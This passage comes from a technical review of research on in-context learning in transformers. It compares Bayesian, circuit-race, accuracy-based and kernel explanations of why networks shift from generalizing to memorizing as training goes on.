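The formula uses only three constants per map. An earlier method for such mixtures fitted a separate weight for every combination of training time and diversity, which would take more than 900 weights for many of these maps, and it couldn't predict combinations left out of the fit. However, the combinations used to test the formula came from the same maps as those used to fit it, so most of them probably had close neighbors in the fit. The formula did less well on the longer urn runs, which are a harder test because they extend beyond the original training time.

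Wider networks memorized more. The fitted β fell exponentially as the researchers widened the layers between the attention layers, which in the formula means a weaker penalty on complexity. This matches the higher thresholds that Raventós and colleagues found when they enlarged their small network. However, the formula doesn't predict how much β falls, because the researchers fitted β separately at each width.

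### How Bayesian the transformers are

The discount on evidence is the account's largest departure from Bayes' rule. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculate how quickly a real Bayesian learner would memorize in the same urn setting. Their learner knows how many urns and types of ball there are, but has to infer the contents of the urns from N training sequences of T balls each. With D urns and K types of ball, its average loss exceeds that of the memorizing predictor by about

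D(K - 1) / 2NT

For a task with 512 urns, 8 types of ball and 128 balls per sequence, this excess would fall to about 0.003 after 5,120 sequences. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a transformer on an urn task of this size for up to 10 million steps, with 64 new sequences at each step. A transformer that sees each sequence only once evidently learns far less from it than it would by applying Bayes' rule.

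This inefficiency comes from the training procedure, not from transformers themselves. Cagnetta and Christensen trained transformers on fixed collections of sequences, tuned the training settings and kept the version of each network with the lowest loss on fresh sequences from the training urns. These networks memorized once the total number of balls exceeded roughly DK, as the theory predicts without any fitted constants. The data required therefore grows in proportion to the number of urns, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues found that the required number of training steps grows faster than that. Cagnetta and Christensen call the earlier account phenomenological because it assumes the power law and the preference for simplicity instead of deriving them.

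Wurgaft and colleagues accept that the transformers aren't ideal Bayesian learners. They borrow an approach from cognitive science called rational analysis, which explains behavior as the best adaptation to the data under given constraints. In their view, whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions, and theirs are a preference for simplicity and an inefficient use of data. But almost any behavior can count as Bayesian if one can choose the constraints after seeing it. The account avoids this problem to the extent that the same few constants predict behavior across many conditions.

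Removing α, β or γ made the formula's predictions worse. Without α, it predicted that memorizing would take over much too quickly, and without β, it penalized complexity too heavily. These results are evidence against the unadjusted version, in which evidence accumulates in proportion to N and the prior follows program length directly.

The derivation of the discount is loose. It describes the summed power law as the loss that training has removed, but each term is the excess loss that remains at that step. It also treats γ as a constant, although by definition γ depends on a predictor's average loss, which varies with the predictor and with D. The formula may still describe the outputs well, but the good fit is weak evidence for this explanation of N^(1-α).

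The complexity estimate failed in one group of experiments, classification with 16-dimensional items. Transformers memorized when there were few items, although the compressed programs for the two predictors were about the same size. For the three maps from these experiments, the researchers multiplied the size of the generalizing program by five, which restored a good fit. They consider it a crucial limitation that the method assumes a link between program length and difficulty for a transformer, and they suggest measuring complexity from the network's weights instead.

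The account also doesn't cover the start of training. At N = 0, the formula predicts that an untrained network generalizes almost perfectly. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply it only once some mixture of the two predictors approximates the network's outputs well, as judged by a cutoff they chose by hand. The account can't explain how the network acquires either predictor.

The formula also doesn't cover new tasks, because the researchers fitted and tested it only on sequences from the training tasks. A full Bayesian treatment would probably require a different formula for new tasks, because p in this one depends on N and D but not on the sequence the network is given. Under Bayes' rule, that sequence is also evidence about which predictor to use. If the odds were even after training and a sequence from a new urn was 20 times as probable under the generalizing predictor, the odds should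 become 20 to 1 in its favor, but the formula would leave them even.

### Outputs and mechanisms

A good description of the network's outputs doesn't show that the network computes a posterior. Wurgaft and colleagues don't claim to have found a posterior inside the network, and they leave the mechanism to future research.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) studies two-layer transformers trained on a finite set of Markov chains and finds separate circuits for memorizing and generalizing. The memorizing circuit averages information from the whole sequence into a single vector, which represents the posterior probabilities of the training chains. Replacing this vector with one from a different chain's sequence made the network produce predictions for that other chain.

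This is good evidence that a memorizing transformer infers which task it faces in a roughly Bayesian way, but not that the balance between the two circuits is a posterior probability. Gibson and colleagues attribute the choice between the circuits at low task diversity to which one forms faster.

The generalizing solution might also be a partly learned version of the memorizing one, rather than a separate predictor within the network. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) analyzes the regression task with kernel methods, which can't form circuits. These methods first learn the parts of the memorizing predictor that depend on the mean and covariance of the training tasks. At that point, their predictions approximate ridge regression, the generalizing solution. Further training adds higher-order statistics, which describe the particular set of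 training tasks more precisely, and performance on new tasks gets worse.

To test this in transformers, Turnbull and Simon kept the number of tasks at 256 and changed how the tasks were distributed. They adjusted one set so that its fourth-order statistics matched those of a normal distribution, and a transformer trained on it generalized throughout the run. A transformer trained on a partly adjusted set began to memorize, but later than one trained on ordinary random tasks.

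This is a problem for explanations based only on the number of tasks, and possibly for the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues. The fully and partly adjusted sets contain the same number of tasks and should compress to about the same size. If the loss gap between the two predictors is also similar, the formula gives similar crossover times for both sets, even though the transformers behaved very differently.

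### Whether generalization lasts

Raventós and colleagues disagree with Wurgaft and colleagues about what would happen above the task-diversity threshold if training continued. Raventós and colleagues trained their small network for 2 million steps, four times as long as before. Below its threshold of about 2^11.5 tasks, the network first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. The time of closest approach grew as D^0.47, where D is the number of tasks, so quadrupling the tasks multiplied that time by only about 1.9. Above 2^10 tasks this pattern broke down, and the networks were still approaching ridge regression when training ended. Raventós and colleagues take this as evidence that the threshold marks a real change in how the networks learn, and not just a lack of training.

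They also compared the weights of their trained networks. Networks trained on many tasks lay in the same low-loss region as networks trained on an unlimited supply of tasks, while large loss barriers separated networks trained on fewer than 2^13 tasks from that region. This shows that the networks trained on many tasks had reached much the same solution as those trained on unlimited tasks by the end of training, but not that they would have kept it if training had continued.

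Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the distance to ridge regression alone is misleading. They use a relative distance that is 0 when the transformer matches the generalizing predictor and 1 when it matches the memorizing one:

½ + (distance to G - distance to M) / (2 × distance between G and M)

Suppose the generalizing predictor G (ridge regression) and the memorizing predictor M are 0.25 apart. A transformer that is 0.10 from G and 0.30 from M has a relative distance of 0.10. If training reduces these distances to 0.06 and 0.22, the transformer has moved closer to G, but its relative distance has risen to 0.18. Wurgaft and colleagues observed this pattern in regression with 256 and 512 tasks. They conclude that memorization continues to increase above the threshold and would probably predominate eventually.

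The measurements show that such networks do not move only toward the generalizing predictor. The theory's long-term prediction is less certain. With a constant learning rate, the relative distance often leveled off before reaching 1, contrary to the theory. Gradually lowering the learning rate helped, but not reliably. In one regression experiment, it worked with 500 warm-up steps (in which the learning rate rises from zero) but failed with 5,000. The formula also allows generalization to last indefinitely in the limit where the two predictors become so similar that ΔL approaches zero.

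A network may also lack the capacity to memorize all the tasks. In the Markov chain experiments, Gibson and colleagues measured how long a transformer generalized before its training loss fell below what generalizing alone could achieve. The time was roughly proportional to 1 / (7,000 - D)², where D is the number of chains. Going from 3,000 chains to 6,000 would make generalization last 16 times as long, and at 7,000 it would never end. Gibson and colleagues hypothesize that a network trained on more than 7,000 chains can't reliably store and retrieve them. The loss was still slowly falling in such networks, so the researchers can't rule out later memorization.

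Cagnetta and Christensen consider transience inevitable as the training data grow, unless something prevents it, such as limited capacity or training time. Gibson and colleagues' threshold would be one such limit. This explanation is harder to apply to the main network of Raventós and colleagues, because widening that network did not raise its threshold.

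## Other explanations of the shift from generalizing to memorizing

Wurgaft and colleagues attribute this shift to a preference for simplicity that growing evidence eventually outweighs. But the same pattern could appear because one circuit learns faster than another, or because stored answers become more accurate as examples repeat. The generalizing solution could also be an unfinished version of the memorizing one. These explanations all predict similar learning curves, so choosing between them requires other evidence, such as differences between runs or the effect of slowing down a single circuit.

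### Complexity measured from the weights

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, measured complexity with the local learning coefficient instead of compressed code. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on the regression problem of Raventós and colleagues. One transformer had an unlimited supply of tasks, and the others had between 1 and 32,768. Each run lasted 150,000 steps, with 1,024 fresh sequences per step and no weight decay. Each set of tasks contained all the smaller sets, so the researchers could compare every network on the same familiar task.

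They recorded each network's predictions on 512 sequences at about 2,200 points during training. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to plot each run as a path on a plane. One direction on this plane matched the difference between the memorizing predictor and the generalizing one, ridge regression, although the analysis had used neither. With few tasks, the path went straight to the memorizing predictor. As the number of tasks grew, the path bent further toward ridge regression before turning away. With 362 tasks or more, it went to ridge regression and stayed there.

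| Training tasks | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Predictions at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | memorizing |
| 32 | 3,180 | memorizing |
| 64 | 9,200 | memorizing |
| 128 | 14,700 | memorizing |
| 256 | 29,700 | in between |
| 512 | 34,400 | generalizing |

The plane captures only 27.5% of the variation in the predictions, and this kind of analysis can produce bends even from a random walk. Carroll and colleagues trust the bends because they coincide with a fall and rise in the loss on new tasks.

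They explain the paths with the free energy formula, nL + λ log n, treating training steps as added data. With few tasks, the memorizing solution should have both the lower loss L and the lower coefficient λ, so ridge regression never has the lower free energy. With more tasks, the memorizing solution should still have the lower loss but a higher coefficient, so its free energy is lower only once n is large enough. With very many tasks, the difference in loss is so small that the switch to memorizing would come after training has ended.

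The measured coefficients partly fit this explanation. The memorizing networks' coefficient rose with the number of tasks and passed that of the ridge solution at around the point where transience began. But it leveled off above 32 tasks, even though storing 128 tasks should take more precisely set weights than storing 32. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these networks only approximated the memorizing predictor. Between 32 and 128 tasks, the training step with the lowest loss on new tasks moved from 3,180 to 14,700. If that step marks the switch and the coefficients stayed the same, the formula implies that the loss gap shrank about fourfold. The gap did shrink as the number of tasks grew, but the researchers used the formula to predict trends, not times.

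The coefficients are uncertain. The estimates for the memorizing solution come from networks trained on few tasks, and some of the sampling runs for those networks had not settled. Above the threshold, no network reached the memorizing solution, so its coefficient could not be measured there.

The threshold is also a problem for the explanation, because the formula predicts that every network trained on a finite number of tasks will eventually memorize. Carroll and colleagues consider three possible causes of the threshold, which are limited capacity, too little training and a loss of flexibility late in training, when the coefficients of all the networks fell. Smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, which fits the capacity explanation, but Carroll and colleagues reach no firm conclusion. They say the threshold may instead be a case of "non-Bayesian pre-training", in which gradient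 descent fails to follow the posterior.

### A race between two circuits

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) explains the effect of task diversity by learning speed. A one-layer transformer receives 100 items, each with one of two labels, and must label another item that matches one of them. It can copy the label from the context or recall it from its weights. Task diversity here is the number of item-label pairs used in training. The network memorized the labels when there were far fewer than 10,000 pairs and learned to copy when there were far more.

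In the simplified model, an attention circuit copies labels, a separate circuit stores them, and the network adds the two circuits' scores. The circuits affect each other only through the loss. The copying circuit learns at a speed proportional to the average probability that the storage circuit gives to the wrong label. This probability starts at 50%, and when it has fallen to 5%, the copying circuit learns ten times more slowly. If the storage circuit finishes memorizing first, copying never develops.

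The time the copying circuit needs is proportional to the context length N and doesn't depend on the number of pairs. The time the storage circuit needs grew roughly as the number of pairs to the power 0.7, so ten times as many pairs took about five times as long. Setting the two times equal gives a diversity threshold proportional to N^(1/0.7), or about N^1.43. The exponent measured in the original transformer was about 1.41. This is good evidence for the race explanation, because the 0.7 came from storage circuits trained separately. Those circuits could also memorize 50,000 pairs, so a lack of capacity can't explain a threshold near 10,000.

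The race explanation also predicts large differences between runs. The time needed to learn copying depends exponentially on the initial strength of attention to matching items, so small differences between random starts can determine which circuit forms first. Among about 250 runs near the threshold, most either learned to copy fairly early or never did. This split is evidence against posterior averaging, which predicts that the runs should end with similar mixtures, but it is not evidence against posterior sampling.

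Nguyen and Reddy also tested the effect of balancing the labels in the context. In ordinary sequences, the correct label is slightly more likely to be the more common one, which pushes the attention circuit in the right direction at the start of training. When every sequence had exactly 50 labels of each kind, the threshold rose greatly and many runs never learned to copy. Balancing the labels should hardly affect the complexity or accuracy of copying once a network has learned it, so a formula that contains only complexity and accuracy would have trouble predicting this result.

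The race between the copying and storage circuits is a more convincing explanation of why the network generalizes first than of why it later stops. Once copying works, little loss remains, so the storage circuit learns very slowly. Weight decay keeps shrinking the copying circuit, and as storage improves, the loss does less to counteract this. Without weight decay, copying persists in the simplified model, and the transformer stopped copying only when the researchers regularized the attention weights more heavily than the other weights.

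Carroll and colleagues' transformers switched to memorizing without any weight decay. The labeling and regression tasks may differ because copying and storing can both bring the loss close to zero in labeling, whereas in regression the memorizing predictor is strictly more accurate on the training tasks. In regression, the loss alone can therefore push a network away from ridge regression.

### A race at low diversity and a capacity limit at high diversity

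Gibson and colleagues found evidence for both a race and a capacity limit in transformers trained on Markov chains. They traced the circuits by replacing the signal along one internal connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. The generalizing circuit is an induction head, whose second layer attends to earlier occurrences of the current state. In the memorizing circuit, which they call a task-recognition head, the second layer instead averages information about neighboring pairs of states over the whole sequence. A later part of the network converts this average into the predictions of a stored chain.

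With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorized without first forming an induction head. Above this threshold, the induction head formed first, after a time that didn't depend on the number of chains. Gibson and colleagues then slowed the induction head's learning by scaling down part of its gradient, which doesn't change what the network computes from any given weights. This roughly doubled the threshold. When they sped up memorizing by giving the network the identity of the chain in each example, the threshold rose about tenfold.

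Slowing the gradient is the cleaner test, because it leaves the accuracy and complexity of both solutions unchanged. Giving the network the chain's identity makes memorizing simpler as well as faster, since the network no longer has to infer it. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues has no term for the speed of an individual circuit, so it could account for the effect of slowing the gradient only if its fitted constants changed.

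Gibson and colleagues investigated what might limit storage to about 7,000 chains by building a reduced network with only the parts that the task-recognition head needs. The number of chains it could usefully memorize grew roughly exponentially with the size of the averaged vector, until the vector was large enough to hold all the transition probabilities. Removing a layer from the part that decodes the vector reduced this number about tenfold, while adding a layer to the part that encodes pairs of states made almost no difference. The main difficulty therefore seems to be retrieving the right transition probabilities rather than recognizing the chain.

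A separate extrapolation from the share of chains that the networks memorized gives a limit of about 5,000. Networks above the limit should never memorize if it is a limit on capacity, but they eventually should if the evidence for memorizing grows steadily.

### When stored answers become more accurate

A network might also stop using the context because its stored answers have improved. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a model with a predictor that stores a label for each input, another that uses the labels in the context, and a gate that chooses between them. The stored labels become more accurate each time an input recurs in training, but the context predictor's error can't fall below a minimum, because irrelevant labels always affect its predictions somewhat.

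Suppose there are two classes and eight context examples, one of which has an irrelevant label. With a moderate limit on how sharply the context predictor can focus on similar inputs, its loss can't fall below about 0.02. If the true labels contain almost no noise, the main term in the stored predictor's error falls to that level after about 120 examples of the same input. A gate that always picks the more accurate predictor would switch to the stored one around that point, even with no preference for simplicity. Training can approximate such a gate because each fresh example tests the current choice before the network learns from it.

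The gate's output can differ between inputs, so a network could recall the labels of common items while using the context for rare ones. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues gives the memorizing predictor the same weight for every input at a given training time and task diversity. Training on tasks of very unequal frequency could therefore distinguish the two models. It wouldn't test Bayesian learning in general, since a full Bayesian learner would also learn the common tasks first.

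Chan and colleagues found the predicted patterns in transformers trained on artificial data and handwritten characters. They also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a small Google language model, to memorize certain data, which weakened its ability to use the context. When the two predictors could be equally accurate, models sometimes kept using the context. Relative accuracy doesn't determine the outcome in that case, and the researchers acknowledge that transience is more complicated there.

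Cagnetta and Christensen derive a related explanation for the urn task. The generalizing predictor is essentially a linear map from the counts of K types of ball to K predictions, so a learner has to estimate about K² numbers, however many urns there are. The memorizing predictor requires K - 1 numbers for each of the D urns. With 32 types of ball and 512 urns, that is 1,024 numbers for generalizing and 15,872 for memorizing. The learner finds the generalizing predictor first because estimating it takes less data. Simplicity matters in this account too, but through the number of quantities to estimate rather than a separate penalty on program length.

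### Solutions that share a circuit

Most of these accounts assume two separate solutions. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found a case in which the solutions share parts. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer to label handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. Each sequence contained two labeled characters and a third to classify, which always shared a class with one of the first two.

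The network first learned to copy the label of the matching character. Later it learned to recall the character's label and look for that label in the context, even if it was next to the wrong character. This second strategy is a hybrid because it relies on stored associations but fails if the correct label is missing from the context. To see which strategy dominated, the researchers swapped the two labels in the context. Early in training, the network gave the label now next to the matching character, and by the end it gave the label it had learned in training.

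The second layer changed very little during this switch. When Singh and colleagues replaced its weights at earlier points in training with those from the end, the network behaved almost the same, except at the very beginning of training. Instead, the first layer's attention moved from the previous position to the current one, which changed the information reaching the second layer. Copying also emerged quickly only if the hybrid strategy was slowly developing alongside it. So in this network, the hybrid strategy helped copying form before replacing it. Neither a weighted average of two fixed predictors nor a race between independent circuits would predict this.

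Copying persisted when Singh and colleagues used the same image in the context and as the character to classify. This fits the relative-accuracy account, since an identical image is easier to match than another drawing of the same character. It also fits the posterior-weight formula, under which generalization can last if memorizing doesn't achieve a lower loss.

### Generalizing as unfinished memorizing

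Turnbull and Simon derive transience without a second solution at all. In their kernel regression, which relies on a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, one input consists of L examples (x_i, y_i) of a task in d dimensions, together with a new x whose output the method has to predict. The derivation goes roughly as follows:

1. Break the similarity measure into eigenfunctions, the components that kernel regression learns in a fixed order. For the kernels in question, these are approximately polynomials of the input, and the method learns the relevant ones from low degree to high.
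2. Work out how much of each component the target, here the memorizing predictor, contains. Its degree-1 part depends on the mean of the training tasks, and its degree-3 part also involves their covariance. Degree 5 brings in the third-order statistics, degree 7 the fourth-order ones, and so on. The even degrees contribute nothing.
3. Do the same for ridge regression. A mean and a covariance completely describe the normal distribution it assumes, so it lacks the higher-order terms that identify individual training tasks.

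When the contexts are long and the training tasks have a mean near zero and similar variance in every direction, the memorizing predictor cut off at degree 3 is therefore close to ridge regression. Its main term is

d / (L + d + 1) × Σ y_i (x_i · x)

Each known output is weighted in proportion to how similar its input is to the new one. With L examples in d dimensions, this recovers on average a fraction L / (L + d + 1) of the true task, or 54% for 7 examples in 5 dimensions and 96% for 96 examples in 3 dimensions. Learning this term takes about L²d²/2 training sequences, or roughly 8,000 for 16 examples in 8 dimensions, and learning the higher-degree terms takes many more. The calculation agreed with experiments on kernel regression without being fitted to the learning curves.

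To test the theory's prediction about small sets of tasks, Turnbull and Simon chose four tasks in three dimensions with zero mean and the same variance in every direction. A network whose features stayed fixed at random values learned to generalize almost perfectly from these tasks and had still not memorized them after a billion training sequences. Explanations based on the number of tasks would predict rapid memorizing, because four tasks take very little space to store.

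Kernel regression gives the same mean prediction as a Gaussian process, so the kernel account still describes Bayesian inference over functions. The prior gives high-degree terms little variance, but its influence gradually shrinks as the amount of data grows. Unlike the account of Wurgaft and colleagues, the kernel account does not assume a separate generalizing hypothesis with its own posterior probability.

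The kernel account may even explain why their weighted average fits so well. Let G be the generalizing prediction, M the memorizing one and H the difference between them, so that M = G + H. A network that has learned a fraction p of H outputs

G + pH = pM + (1 - p)G

This equals the posterior-weighted average, although the network contains only one partly learned solution. The two accounts predict different outputs if the network learns some parts of H earlier than others, for example the third-order statistics before the fourth-order ones. The network's outputs should then leave the straight line between G and M, which a weighted average of G and M can't do.

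The kernel account could therefore underlie the Bayesian description for regression, but it seems less able to replace that description elsewhere. The theory covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs and relies on several approximations. Turnbull and Simon's experiment on transformers with 256 tasks supports the predicted role of higher-order statistics, but it doesn't show that those transformers lack separate circuits for generalizing and memorizing. In Gibson and colleagues' networks, the two circuits used the second layer in clearly different ways. However, their reduced task-recognition network also learned to generalize when it had enough chains and a large enough vector, so generalizing doesn't always require a separate circuit even there.

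Gradient descent can also lead to either memorization or generalization without the noise that would make it sample from a posterior. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), gradient descent with infinitely small steps always lowered the training loss. The test loss rose during training with 10 tasks and fell steadily with 100.

### Diffusion models

In diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, the training optimum also fails to generalize. For a finite training set, the optimal denoiser averages the training images according to the posterior probability that each one produced the noisy image, and generation always ends at one of the training images. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, study denoisers in which each pixel receives only limited information,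 such as a small patch of the noisy image. In the limit of large datasets and high-dimensional observations, such a model memorizes if this information exceeds the logarithm of the number of training images, and otherwise it generalizes. For 50,000 images, the logarithm is about 10.8 nats. If a patch provides 8 nats, the posterior is about as uncertain as an even choice among 17 images, so the pixel's value is a blend of several. If it provides 12, the posterior concentrates on one. Since different pixels can draw on different images, the result can be a new image. The images from these restricted models closely matched those from ordinary diffusion networks trained for 10 to 30 passes through the data, but the match slowly declined with further training. The theory can't represent other biases that come from the architecture or the learning process. In the theory, the prior over training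 images is the same whether the model memorizes or generalizes, and only the information available to each pixel changes.

### Separating complexity from learning speed

Complexity and speed are hard to separate in ordinary training, because gradient descent may also be quick to find a solution that needs few precisely set weights. Gibson and colleagues' method of scaling the gradient changes how fast a circuit is learned without changing the solutions, but they used it to study the threshold at which the induction head first forms. Slowing the memorizing circuit after a network has generalized would test transience more directly. If learning speed controls the switch, halving that circuit's learning speed should make generalization last about twice as long, whereas a posterior that depends only on loss, complexity and the amount of data would still switch after the same number of sequences.

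The opposite experiment would change complexity while keeping the number of tasks the same. Turnbull and Simon's sets of 256 tasks would be a good starting point, since transformers memorized some sets much later than others. Researchers could estimate the learning coefficient and the loss gap for each set and use the free energy formula to predict the order in which the networks switch. They would also need to measure how quickly a network learns each set when it starts with the same knowledge of ridge regression. If the coefficients and loss gaps were similar but the learning speeds differed, complexity would be a poor explanation for the delay.

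Carroll and colleagues started every network from the same weights, and those trained on 182 and 256 tasks ended up between the two predictors. Training a few hundred networks on these task sets from different random starting weights would show whether they all reach a similar mixture or split into two groups, as Nguyen and Reddy's networks did.

Training a network to memorize first could also show why transience stops at high task diversity. Carroll and colleagues' task sets make this fairly easy, because each contains all the smaller ones. Researchers could let a network memorize 128 tasks, then add tasks a few at a time until it had 512, more than it would normally memorize. If it couldn't achieve a lower loss than ridge regression on the full set, limited capacity would be the likely reason. If it achieved a lower loss and kept it, networks trained in the usual way probably miss the memorizing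 solution because of the path they take during training. If it achieved a lower loss but then returned to ridge regression, that would be strong evidence for a preference for simplicity, since it would be giving up accuracy on its own training tasks.
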